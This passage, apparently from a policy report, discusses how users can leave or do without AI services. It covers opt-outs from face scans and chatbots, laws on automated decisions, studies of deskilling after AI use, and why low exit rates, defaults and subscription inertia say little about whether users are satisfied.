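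Adding the two rows gives the cost that other people's use imposes on someone who leaves, because she is off TikTok in both cases and the only difference is whether the other students are still on it. For the average user, that cost is $59 + $28 = $87 for TikTok and $57 for Instagram. Students without accounts also put a cost on other people's use, offering an average of $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for them to leave Instagram.

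Some students may have exaggerated how much they wanted to be rid of social media, and a four-week break is easier to accept than a permanent one. The amounts also come from students, whose friends are often on the same campus and use the same apps. The amounts should not be used as estimates for AI services.

Other users are less likely to keep someone on a chatbot at home than on Instagram. Instagram is of little use without other people, but a chatbot can help with a tax form even if nobody else has an account. The closest parallel at work is an assistant that keeps a team's notes and assigns tasks. An employee who stops using it may miss decisions that her colleagues no longer write down anywhere else.

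Competition in school and job applications could trap people into using AI. Suppose a teacher gives top marks to the best tenth of essays, and AI improves every essay by about the same amount. If everyone uses it, the ranking barely changes and the students may learn less. A student who stops alone falls behind, so she might keep using AI while wishing the whole class would stop. But AI can also save her several hours a week, whatever her classmates do. If she values those hours enough, she isn't trapped, because she would want to be paid to stop even if the whole class stopped too.

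Researchers could find out by asking students on a course the same two questions: how much they would need to be paid to go without AI for four weeks alone, and how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, for the whole course to do so. Enforcement would be harder than in the original study because, while researchers can check whether an Instagram account is active, a student who has given up one chatbot can open another in a private browser window. Supervised assignments would help. The researchers should also ask separately about marks, time and learning, since a student might want a collective break for one of these reasons and oppose it for another.

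### Testing a rival in the same place

To find the limits a platform sets, the evaluator installs a rival assistant, gives it every permission the platform offers, and attempts the same ten tasks with it and with the built-in assistant. The tasks below are adapted from the Commission's list of Android features but would work on most phones.

| Task | What the assistant needs |
|---|---|
| Start by voice while the screen is off | Constant listening for its wake word |
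| Start from the home button and explain the page on display | The button and the screen's contents |
| Offer a flight number when a friend asks for it in a chat | Permission to make suggestions unprompted |
| Find an address saved in another app | Central access to apps' data |
| Translate a conversation as it happens | Continuous access to the microphone |
| Send a message through the user's usual app | A direct connection to that app |
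| Order a shopping list from a supermarket's app | Control of other apps' screens |
| Turn on "do not disturb" | Access to system settings |
| Summarise a document without an internet connection | An AI model stored on the phone |
| Finish a long task while the user does something else | Permission to run in the background |

The evaluator should attempt each task several times and record whether the assistant completed it, how many extra steps the user needed, and, if it failed, which function was missing. A failure may be the rival's own fault, so the evaluator should repeat failed tasks after supplying the missing information by hand, for example by pasting in the address. Suppose the built-in assistant completes nine tasks, while the rival completes five on its own and three more with this help. The rival was capable of those three tasks but lacked access to the information they required.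 For any tasks the rival still fails, the evaluator has to check whether the platform offers the necessary function to outside developers.

An alternative may be acceptable even if it lacks some functions. Most people can press a button instead of speaking a wake word, but a blind user or someone with limited use of their hands may depend on voice control. The evaluator should ask users which of the ten tasks they need before comparing totals. The test should also be repeated after major software updates, especially after Google's August 2027 deadline.

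For a service that people use in groups, the evaluator can run another trial in which one team member stops using the shared assistant for a week while the others continue. The evaluator records which files, decisions and deadlines she misses, then repeats the trial in another week with the whole team stopping. If she manages well only when everyone stops, the team can really leave together, but she can leave alone only in name. Better data export wouldn't change that, but the team could agree to keep its decisions in a document that everyone can open without the assistant.

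## Doing without AI: human alternatives and retained skills

Whether users can do a task without AI depends partly on what the provider offers and partly on what they can do themselves. A bank customer with a missing payment needs a clerk who answers the phone and can trace it. Someone who has let an assistant write all her letters for three years needs to be able to write one herself. Evaluators should test these separately, because a bank can improve its phone line in a month, but a provider can't make up for a user's years without practice.

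### Comparing the AI route with the human one

A parity test gives the same problems to testers on both routes and compares waiting time, price, success rate, staff authority and any penalty for avoiding the AI. These are invented results for the bank:

| | Chatbot | Phone line |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time until the problem is solved | 6 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Price | Free | £2 per request |
| Problems solved | 21 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
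| Authority | Can trace a payment | Can trace and refund a payment |
| Penalty | None | Customer loses the "digital" savings rate |

The evaluator should assign the problems to the chatbot or the phone line at random, because the bank's own records could make the phone line look worse than it is. Many customers phone only after the chatbot has failed to solve their problem. The clock should start when the tester begins looking for help and stop when the problem is solved, so that a fast but useless answer doesn't count as a success.

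A bank can't be expected to make its human service exactly as cheap and fast as its chatbot, because clerks cost more than software. On Olsaretti's objective standard, a slower route can still be acceptable if it lets customers do what they need to. Customers who phone pay £2 more than those who use the chatbot, whether the bank calls the difference a fee or a discount. Comparing the human route with what the bank offered before the chatbot is more informative. If clerks used to answer free of charge within five minutes, and the bank dismissed most of them when it introduced the chatbot, it made the human route worse. Taking a savings rate away from customers who phone is harder to defend than charging them the fee, because the rate has nothing to do with the cost of answering a call.

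### Declining a face scan at the airport

At American airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) photographs travellers at the ID check and compares each face with the photo on the ID. By April 2025 the cameras were at more than 250 airports. Travellers may decline, and an officer then compares the face and the ID photo by eye. According to *TSA's face scan is two programs* (van der Velde, 2026), the agency promises that declining "will not take longer" and that nobody will lose their place in line.

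In *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harms from AI, analysed 420 responses from travellers about flights from 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Only four respondents said an officer had asked for their consent, and 187 had seen a sign about the right to opt out.

Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 weren't sure. Another 174 did not ask. Of these, 83 didn't know they could, 48 said the camera had scanned them before they had a chance, and 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences. The other eight answered only that they had not asked.

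The success rate therefore depends on whom the evaluator counts. The manual check worked for 82% of those who asked for it. If everyone who was unaware, too late or afraid would also have declined the photo, it worked for 195 of 403 people, or 48%. Some of the 83 might have been happy to have their photo taken, so the rate among respondents who wanted the manual check was probably between these figures.

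TSA did not always keep its promise about time. Twenty-seven travellers described extra manual screening after they opted out, and one of them missed a flight partly because of the delay. In March 2025 an officer in Las Vegas kept a traveller waiting for about ten minutes and suggested "just allowing the photo next time". At the same airport that month, another officer told a traveller who declined, "That's fine, you just have to tell me." Of the 192 respondents who described how officers treated them, 130 reported negative treatment.

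The survey was open to anyone, so the respondents were not a random sample. Van der Velde suspects that it attracted people with something to complain about, which would exaggerate the bad treatment. But the group's campaign also told people about the right to opt out, so respondents probably knew more about it than most travellers do. For better figures, researchers could send testers through randomly chosen checkpoints, have half of them opt out, and time everyone.

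*You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (Miller, 2026) tells readers that they can opt out, almost certainly without major repercussions. The survey is consistent with this, since most people who asked succeeded and a scolding is not a major repercussion. But The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns* reports the legal scholar Redmon's view that the ability to decline often exists only in theory, because travellers are unlikely to know about it and many signs use vague terms such as "biometric identity technology". Miller and Redmon mostly address different conditions for a usable exit. Travellers who know about the manual check can usually get it, but many don't know about it.

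The checkpoint procedure makes this worse because inserting an ID turns on the camera, so a traveller who waits for the officer to mention the photo may already be too late to decline it. A bill in Congress would reverse the default by having people check IDs unless a traveller opts in to a face scan, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*.

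An evaluator should also check what the manual route still collects. Travellers who decline the photo must still put their ID in the machine, so declining does not protect images of their ID. Van der Velde reports that in September 2026 government auditors found that the machine's vendor had been able to extract images of licences and passports while fixing faults, without TSA's knowledge.

### Reaching a person in customer service

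In December 2023 the research firm Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers about AI in customer service. About 64% said they would prefer that companies not use it, and their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. These answers don't show how often customers can reach one.

Testers can contact a company at different times of day with problems its chatbot can't solve, and record how long it takes to reach someone who can. A transfer to a clerk doesn't count if the clerk sees the same screen as the chatbot and can't issue a refund either. Testers should also record whether they had to explain the problem again, and what happened when they asked for a person in their first message. They can compare the waiting times with the limit in California's 15-minute rule, which takes effect in January.

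### AI that comes with the job, the course or the search engine

Some employers and schools require people to use AI. In April 2025 Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told its staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and that it would add questions about AI use to performance reviews. Teams would also have to show why AI couldn't do the work before they asked for more staff. Ohio State University announced in June 2025 that it would build AI into every undergraduate's studies, starting with the class of 2029.

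Employers have always chosen their staff's tools, and a bookkeeper can't insist on paper ledgers, but requiring a result is different from requiring a method. If two programmers deliver equally good work on time and the one who uses no AI gets a worse review for it, the company is penalising her for not using AI. A parity test would compare reviews, pay and workload for people with similar output. At a university, it would check whether a student who objects to AI can do another assignment for the same credit, by the same deadline and without having to explain her beliefs to each teacher. A course that teaches how AI works may reasonably offer no such alternative.

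In search and office software, the difficulty is more often that AI is switched on by default. Singh (2026), in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI*, describes AI summaries above search results, AI tools in the menus of a Mac and AI pop-ups in a note-taking app. When one user wanted search without AI, Google Search suggested DuckDuckGo, a competitor that lets users leave AI features off. Obsidian, another note-taking app, adds AI only if the user installs a plug-in. People can still find software without AI, but they may have to change provider, with the effort and expense that involves. In a poll accompanying Singh's article, 64% of 104 voters wanted fewer AI features, but readers of an article about avoiding AI are not a representative sample of the public.

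Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, argues that the usual advice to change the settings or stop using the product offers a false choice. Someone may turn off location tracking in one app while another app needs it, and giving up a smartphone means losing touch with one's community. Kane is writing mainly about data, and the argument applies better to tools people are required to use than to a writing assistant, which most people can easily ignore. Kane points to white-collar workers who resist adopting AI and to Californian drivers organising against self-driving cars. In Hirschman's terms, they are using voice, as people do when leaving would mean losing their job.

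### What the law grants

No general right to avoid AI exists in the EU or the United States. The rights that do exist mostly concern decisions that software makes about people:

| Law | What people can get | Main limits | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Freedom from fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Since May 2018 |
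| California's rules on automated decision-making | Notice, an explanation and an opt-out for significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, credit or healthcare | No opt-out if the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision; other exceptions for some hiring, admissions and work allocation | Existing uses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI act | Human review after an adverse decision | Only as far as is practicable for the business | From January 2027 |
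| EU rules on financial services sold at a distance | A person to talk to when the firm uses a chatbot or similar tool | Mainly before the customer signs a contract | Since 19 June 2026 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A human decision before a platform suspends or closes a worker's account | Covers only work arranged through digital platforms | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

Under the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or on consent to make automated decisions must still let people ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If a bank's software rejects an online loan application, the applicant can therefore usually get a person to look at it, but only afterwards. California's exception for appeals has much the same effect.

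None of these laws would let an employee refuse to use an AI writing tool, because the tool makes no decision about her. They also wouldn't help the gardener get a person on the phone to fix her agent. In December 2025, Spain passed a law that goes further on customer service. It bars large companies from relying on automated answers alone and gave them a year to adapt.

### When a person only confirms the machine's answer

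A company can nominally satisfy a requirement for human involvement by paying someone to approve whatever the system decides. In their guidance on Article 22, European regulators therefore ask for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. California requires a reviewer who understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently.

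Courts have also examined whether human involvement in a decision is more than a formality. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Earlier that year the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that these reviews were much more than symbolic.

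To tell whether reviewers think for themselves, it is better to give them test cases with known errors than to measure the share of decisions they overturn. If the software is right 97% of the time, a careful reviewer will agree with it in about 97% of cases and one who never reads the file will agree in 100%, a difference that is easy to miss. If an evaluator mixes 20 wrong rejections of invented applicants into a week's work, a reviewer who corrects 16 of them offers a real alternative to the software's decision, while one who corrects two does not.

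If reviewers miss most of the errors, the company could have them decide before they see the software's answer. That takes longer, so it may suit appeals better than routine cases. The evaluator should also record how long reviewers have for each file, since forty seconds is too short to reconsider a mortgage application.

### Colonoscopy without the computer

A right to do without AI is of little use to people who can no longer do the task. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that this can happen to experts. Four Polish clinics had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months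 before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

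The study was not an experiment, so something else may have changed at the same time. The reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so it is hard to be sure that the two groups were alike. The doctors were also busier in the later period. The study covers 1,382 colonoscopies from that period and 795 from the earlier one, including those done with the software on. Tired doctors may find fewer growths with or without AI. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other study with direct evidence that AI had eroded clinicians' skills, and called this one an early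 signal.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before | With AI | After |
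|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was turned off than before it was introduced. The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but they did not keep the gain. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change. They had also gained more than a year of ordinary experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

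Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A doctor who expects the software to point things out may look less carefully when it is off, but start looking carefully again once it is gone for good. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to outages, and the Norwegian result is more relevant to leaving. A hospital that cancels its subscription might see worse results in the first weeks than after several months, so an evaluator who tests doctors only once could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

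### Fractions, reading and school mathematics

Students are in a different position because many use AI before they have the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those without it, but 17% worse on an exam where no one could use AI. A version designed to guide students towards the answer reduced the harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* itself looked for the same pattern outside an experiment, in millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform. It compared problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they couldn't, and found that AI had reduced both study time and learning.

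*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through a series of problems, and others had no AI. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalized for wrong answers.

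| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: had AI / no AI | Skipped: had AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but not weak participants in the AI group who had copied the answers. In the second experiment, the researchers used a pretest instead, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping problems was no longer statistically significant.

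The assistant already had the solution to every fraction problem, so a newer model would hardly have changed the results. The length of the experiments matters more, because nobody loses the ability to add fractions in 15 minutes. The group without AI had just practised on about a dozen problems, so much of the gap may come from practice that the other group missed. The results also don't show whether the gap lasts until the next day.

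Scores differed considerably with how people had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn from the start.

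AI can also teach more than a human-taught class. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with a well-taught class in a Harvard physics course. Students learned more from the tutor, and in less time. An evaluator should therefore record what kind of help an assistant gives by default, and whether users can set it to give hints instead of answers.

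### Bans and outages

When a service suddenly becomes unavailable, researchers can observe how its users respond without having to recruit participants. In an early case, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 31 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. Developers elsewhere in Europe kept their access, so researchers could compare Italian developers with them.

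The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

Suppose Italian programmers made ten code changes a day before the ban and six after it, while programmers elsewhere went from ten to nine. Italian output fell by four, but one of those four probably had some other cause, such as an approaching holiday, so the estimated effect of the ban is a loss of three changes a day. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, which researchers can partly check by comparing their trends in the weeks before it.

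*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) applied the method to more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose at the same time, so some developers may have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT rather than by managing without it.

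Their later analysis of over 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found more mixed effects. Less experienced developers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. GitHub's records don't show who had been using ChatGPT, so the averages in both analyses include people the ban didn't affect. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so people had hardly had time to lose a skill, and the ban can only show how much the interruption disrupted their work.

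To detect lost skill, researchers need to compare people's work during an outage with their own work before they first used AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did this in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. During occasional outages, agents who had used the software for some time still handled chats faster than before they got it, and the improvement was greater for those who had used it longer. They had apparently learned from the suggestions. The agents read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, which may have taught them more than an AI system that answers customers by itself would.

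Evaluators can use the same approach with a provider's published outage times and a customer's own records. They should leave out the first few minutes, when people are mostly reloading the page. An outage at a quiet time, or one users knew about in advance, would make doing without AI look easier than it is.

### Whether losing a skill matters

Most adults are slower at long division than their grandparents were, but few have suffered for it, because calculators are cheap, reliable and made by many companies. Losing a skill to AI may be equally harmless, and it doesn't tie anyone to one provider. A translator who can no longer work unaided has lost the option of giving up AI altogether, but she can still switch to a rival assistant.

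Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, trace the worry about losing skills back to Plato, who had Socrates warn that writing would make people forgetful. They give three reasons why AI might be different: it can replace judgement as well as memory or arithmetic, companies often design it to keep people using it, and it learns about its users while they practise less. The first is the most convincing. A person who can't do long division can still tell that a restaurant bill of £4,000 is wrong, but someone who has stopped judging contracts for themselves may not notice a bad clause. The second and third depend on the product, and don't apply to a tool that keeps no memory of the user and whose maker earns nothing from extra use.

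Margondai and colleagues theorize that dependence grows unnoticed until it passes a threshold beyond which people find it difficult to work independently. At the extreme, people come to prefer being dependent, which the researchers call "preference inversion". This idea has the same weakness as a sixth condition for a live exit, because it lets a theorist treat a user's satisfaction as a symptom of dependence. The claim that unaided ability declines with delegation is easier to test, and the evidence is mixed. Margondai and colleagues themselves describe the pattern as convergent, not conclusive.

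They also accept that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. Their concern is that relearning takes time, and that people may not have that time when they need the skill. This gives a practical way to judge the objection. The loss is probably harmless if the user can wait, buy another tool or pay a person to do the job. It is more serious in the following cases:

- The task can't wait, as when a doctor's software fails during an examination.
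- The user needs the skill to check the AI's work.
- Other skills depend on it. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which students need for algebra.
- Everyone delegates the task at once, so that no person is left to hire.

The gardener could let her agent word her invoices for years without much risk. But if it also prices her jobs, she may eventually be unable to tell when a quote is too low. She could then no longer check the agent's prices or go back to setting her own.

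### Testing retained ability

The simplest test is to have people do a few tasks unaided every three months and compare the results with a baseline from before they started using AI. Each round needs new tasks of the same difficulty. Participants should get a small payment for accuracy, because otherwise a low score could mean that they didn't try. A comparison group that keeps working without AI shows how much scores change for other reasons.

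Suppose 20 translators who use an assistant each translate ten short passages unaided, and another 20 who work without one do the same. These results are invented:

| Acceptable translations, out of 200 | Baseline | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Translators who use the assistant | 180 (90%) | 150 (75%) |
| Translators who don't | 180 (90%) | 176 (88%) |

Translators who used the assistant lost 15 percentage points and the others lost 2, so using it led to an estimated loss of 13 points. The 95% margin of error is about 10 points if every passage is independent evidence. It would be wider in practice, because ten passages by one translator provide less information than ten by different people. With only two passages per translator, the margin would be more than 20 points, and the test could not distinguish this loss from chance.

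The evaluator should record how long each passage takes, since some people keep their accuracy but need twice the time. The assistant's users should then work without it for a week and retake the test. If they return to 88%, they can still leave, and the evaluator can count a week of slower work among the drawbacks of leaving. If they are still at 75% after a month, doing without AI is not a realistic alternative for work that needs the old standard.

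Many users will have no baseline because they started using AI years ago. Old work, such as letters or code from before 2022, can sometimes serve as one, though people may have kept only their best. Otherwise the evaluator can compare these users with similar people who don't use AI. That comparison is weaker, because people who were never confident writers may have been the first to have AI write for them.

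## What low exit rates do and do not show

The exit rate is the share of users who take an exit option in a given period. Providers can easily calculate it from their own records, and a low rate seems to show that users are happy. In February 2026, Mozilla began releasing a version of its Firefox browser with a switch that turns off all generative AI features, which it had hurried out after many users objected to its AI plans. In August, Mozilla's chief executive reported that about 1% of users had turned off all the AI features and 3% had turned off particular ones (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026, *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*).

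### Four explanations for 1%

Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* says the switch covers future AI features as well as current ones, stops pop-ups that promote them, and keeps the user's choice after updates. If it works as described, obstruction is unlikely to explain the low rate, but at least four other explanations remain.

Some users who leave Firefox's AI features on may be content with them. Enzor-DeMeo writes that most people found value in features such as translation, and that users were more likely to turn off features closer to generative AI. Others may not know about the switch that turns AI features off, which is in a settings panel that many people never open. Others may know about it and prefer a browser without AI, but never get round to changing the setting. The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* suggests that most people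 who had asked for the switch either didn't follow through or found some of the features useful.

The last possibility is that most users find little to object to in Firefox's AI. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* describes a chatbot in the sidebar, summaries that appear when someone clicks and holds a link, and suggested descriptions for images added to a PDF. Someone who uses none of these features may rarely notice the AI and so have no reason to look for a way to turn it off. The same person might quickly turn off an assistant that interrupted every email.

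Enzor-DeMeo also warns against concluding that people love AI, and cites a survey in which 59% of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. A low rate also doesn't make the switch unimportant. The Next Web reports that Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, and 1% of them would be two million people. The true number may be smaller, because only the desktop version has the switch.

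A simple formula shows why the rate can't settle the matter:

exit rate = share who want to leave × share of those who manage it

These figures for three services are invented:

| Service | Want to leave | Of those, manage to leave | Exit rate | Want to leave but are still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25% | 80% | 1% | 0.25% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 1% | 19% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 30% | 30% |

A and B have the same exit rate, but most people who want to leave A manage to, while hardly any who want to leave B do. C's exit is worse than A's, since half the people who want to leave fail, but its exit rate is much higher because so many want to leave, perhaps after a price rise. An evaluator needs the share of people wanting to leave who succeed, shown in the third column, and can calculate it from the exit rate only after finding out how many people want to leave.

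### Why defaults hold people

Firefox's AI features stay available unless the user blocks them. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* describes three reasons people may keep a default. Keeping it takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as advice, assuming the company chose it because it suits most users. And once people have something, they are less willing to give it up.

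*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 observations. Each set compared people who had to opt out of something with people who had to opt in. On average, making an option the default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 sets with a yes-or-no choice, the difference was about 27 percentage points. If 30% of people would turn on an AI feature themselves, an effect of that size would mean 57% would have it if it were on by default.

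The effect varied widely. It was positive and statistically significant in 46 of the 58 sets, not significant in ten, and reversed in two. Defaults were more effective in consumer decisions, and when people saw them as advice or as the status quo. All three conditions could apply to a feature that arrives in familiar software. But these studies don't show which group got what it wanted, because some people who keep a feature may not want it, and some who never turn it on might have liked it.

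Researchers disagree about how far to trust such averages, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much. The main dispute is about nudges, a broader group of changes to how choices are presented that includes defaults. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data and found an average of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and also found an average close to zero.

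Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both corrections assume true effects spread evenly around their average. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so under that assumption an average near zero would mean that researchers left many negative results unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. Replication Index calculates that even under the two corrections, effects in the expected direction average 0.26 or 0.44. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that the original and corrected averages are both meaningless because the studies measure such different things.

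How much defaults in particular change behavior remains an open question. Mertens and co-authors counted defaults among "structure" interventions, for which Maier and colleagues estimated a corrected average effect of 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Maier and colleagues called the evidence undecided and accepted that some nudges might work even if the average effect is zero. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a default adds 27 points. A provider can measure the effect of its own default by starting a random half of new users with a feature on and the rest with it off. If 70% of the first half and 20% of the second have it on after three months, the default accounts for 50 points.

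### When a new card forces a decision

Most subscriptions renew automatically as long as the payment card works. When a card expires or is lost, the subscription usually ends unless the subscriber enters new details. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses this change in what happens by default to study ten large American subscription services, including newspapers, entertainment and home security.

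The data came from a payment card network and ran from August 2017 to December 2021. The researchers followed 635,021 subscriptions for about two years, all held by people who got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after subscribing. The services lost an average of 2% of their original subscribers in ordinary months, but 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement. Subscriptions dropped sharply at all ten services, though by different amounts.

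Some subscribers might have moved their payments to another card while they waited for the new one. Einav and colleagues checked other spending on the replaced cards and found that purchases of groceries and petrol recovered completely, so people had not stopped using the cards.

Suppose 1,000 people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, using cards that expire in May, and another 1,000 similar subscribers have cards that don't expire that month. In May, 120 subscriptions end in the first group and 20 in the second. About 20 of the 120 would have ended anyway. The other 100 people, or 10% of the first group, had been paying a total of $2,000 a month but did not renew when they had to update their card details.

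We can conclude that all 100 no longer wanted the chatbot only if the new card changed nothing except whether they made a decision, and everyone who let the subscription lapse did so because it wasn't worth the price. The first assumption is plausible, since a card's expiry date has nothing to do with the chatbot's quality. The second is weaker, because typing in card details is a chore. If 30 of the 100 liked the chatbot slightly but couldn't be bothered to find their card, only 70 had been paying for something they didn't want.

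The estimate may also be wrong in the other direction, because some sellers can get a customer's new card details automatically. If that happened for 400 of the 1,000 subscribers, only 600 faced a decision, and the 100 extra losses were 17% of those 600.

Einav and colleagues could not tell why people had stayed, so they fitted two models to their data. In the first, subscribers forget about the subscription in most months but choose correctly whenever they think about it, which they are estimated to do in 18% of months, about once every five or six. In the second, subscribers always have the subscription in mind but find any change a nuisance. Before the new card arrives, the effort of cancelling keeps some people subscribed who would rather leave. Afterwards, the effort of renewing puts off some who would rather stay. Sellers' revenue was on average 87% higher in the first model, and 120%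 higher in the second, than it would have been without this inertia.

Both figures are based on fixed prices and a fixed number of sign-ups. Einav and colleagues point to an experiment with a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some customers evidently expect to forget to cancel. About 20% of subscribers who left for two months or more came back during the study. Some may have lapsed by accident, while others may have taken a break on purpose.

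The results also include a service, which the paper calls J, with both a high exit rate and a lot of inertia. J's subscribers stayed for an average of 9.9 months, but in the first model they would have stayed for only 4.2 if they had been attentive every month. Subscribers to service G stayed for 23.8 months and would have stayed for 20.4. J lost subscribers much faster than G, yet inertia more than doubled J's revenue and added only 14% to G's.

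Einav and colleagues think forgetting probably matters more than effort, but describe their evidence for this as circumstantial. Some surveys suggest that effort matters too. Sheil and colleagues cite one in which 42% of Americans felt locked in to their subscription plans, and another in which 21% of participants said they tended to put off cancelling services they no longer wanted. Those people had not forgotten, and said they were worried the company would pressure them to stay.

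The economist Strulov-Shlain points out in *Discussion*, a set of comments on the paper, that what a designer should change depends on why people don't cancel. A reminder helps people who forget, while people who dread a phone call need a quicker way to cancel. Asking subscribers to renew actively every six months would help in either case. Einav and colleagues estimate that it would remove 45% of the extra revenue in the first model and 48% in the second.

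Their data ends before ChatGPT's release, so the percentages should not be applied to AI subscriptions. A chatbot provider could repeat the analysis with its own payment records. Users of free services have no payment card to replace, but a provider could ask a random sample of them to confirm that they want to keep a feature, and turn it off for those who don't answer.

### Paying people to try the rival

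A person who renews after thinking about it may still be wrong about the alternatives. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this with search engines. They recruited American computer users, nearly all of whom used Google, and recorded their searches for two months with a browser extension. They then assigned the Google users to groups at random. The 1,461 participants who kept the extension until the end gave these results:

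| What the researchers did | Bing's later share of searches |
|---|---|
| Left the choice of search engine alone | 1% |
| Asked people which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Offered people money to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them the same question | 22% |
| Offered people $10 to switch to Bing for two days, then left them alone | About 40% |

When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% chose Bing. From that result alone, one would conclude that the users were content with Google, and that neither forgetting to switch nor the trouble of changing a setting kept them there.

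The researchers offered the third group $1, $10 or $25 to switch to Bing for two weeks, and 58% of those offered $10 did. After the payments stopped, 33% of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing. Their opinion of its quality had risen, and in a later survey of people who had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected. Bing had always been free to try, so they had stayed with Google partly because of a mistaken belief about Bing, which the earlier test missed.

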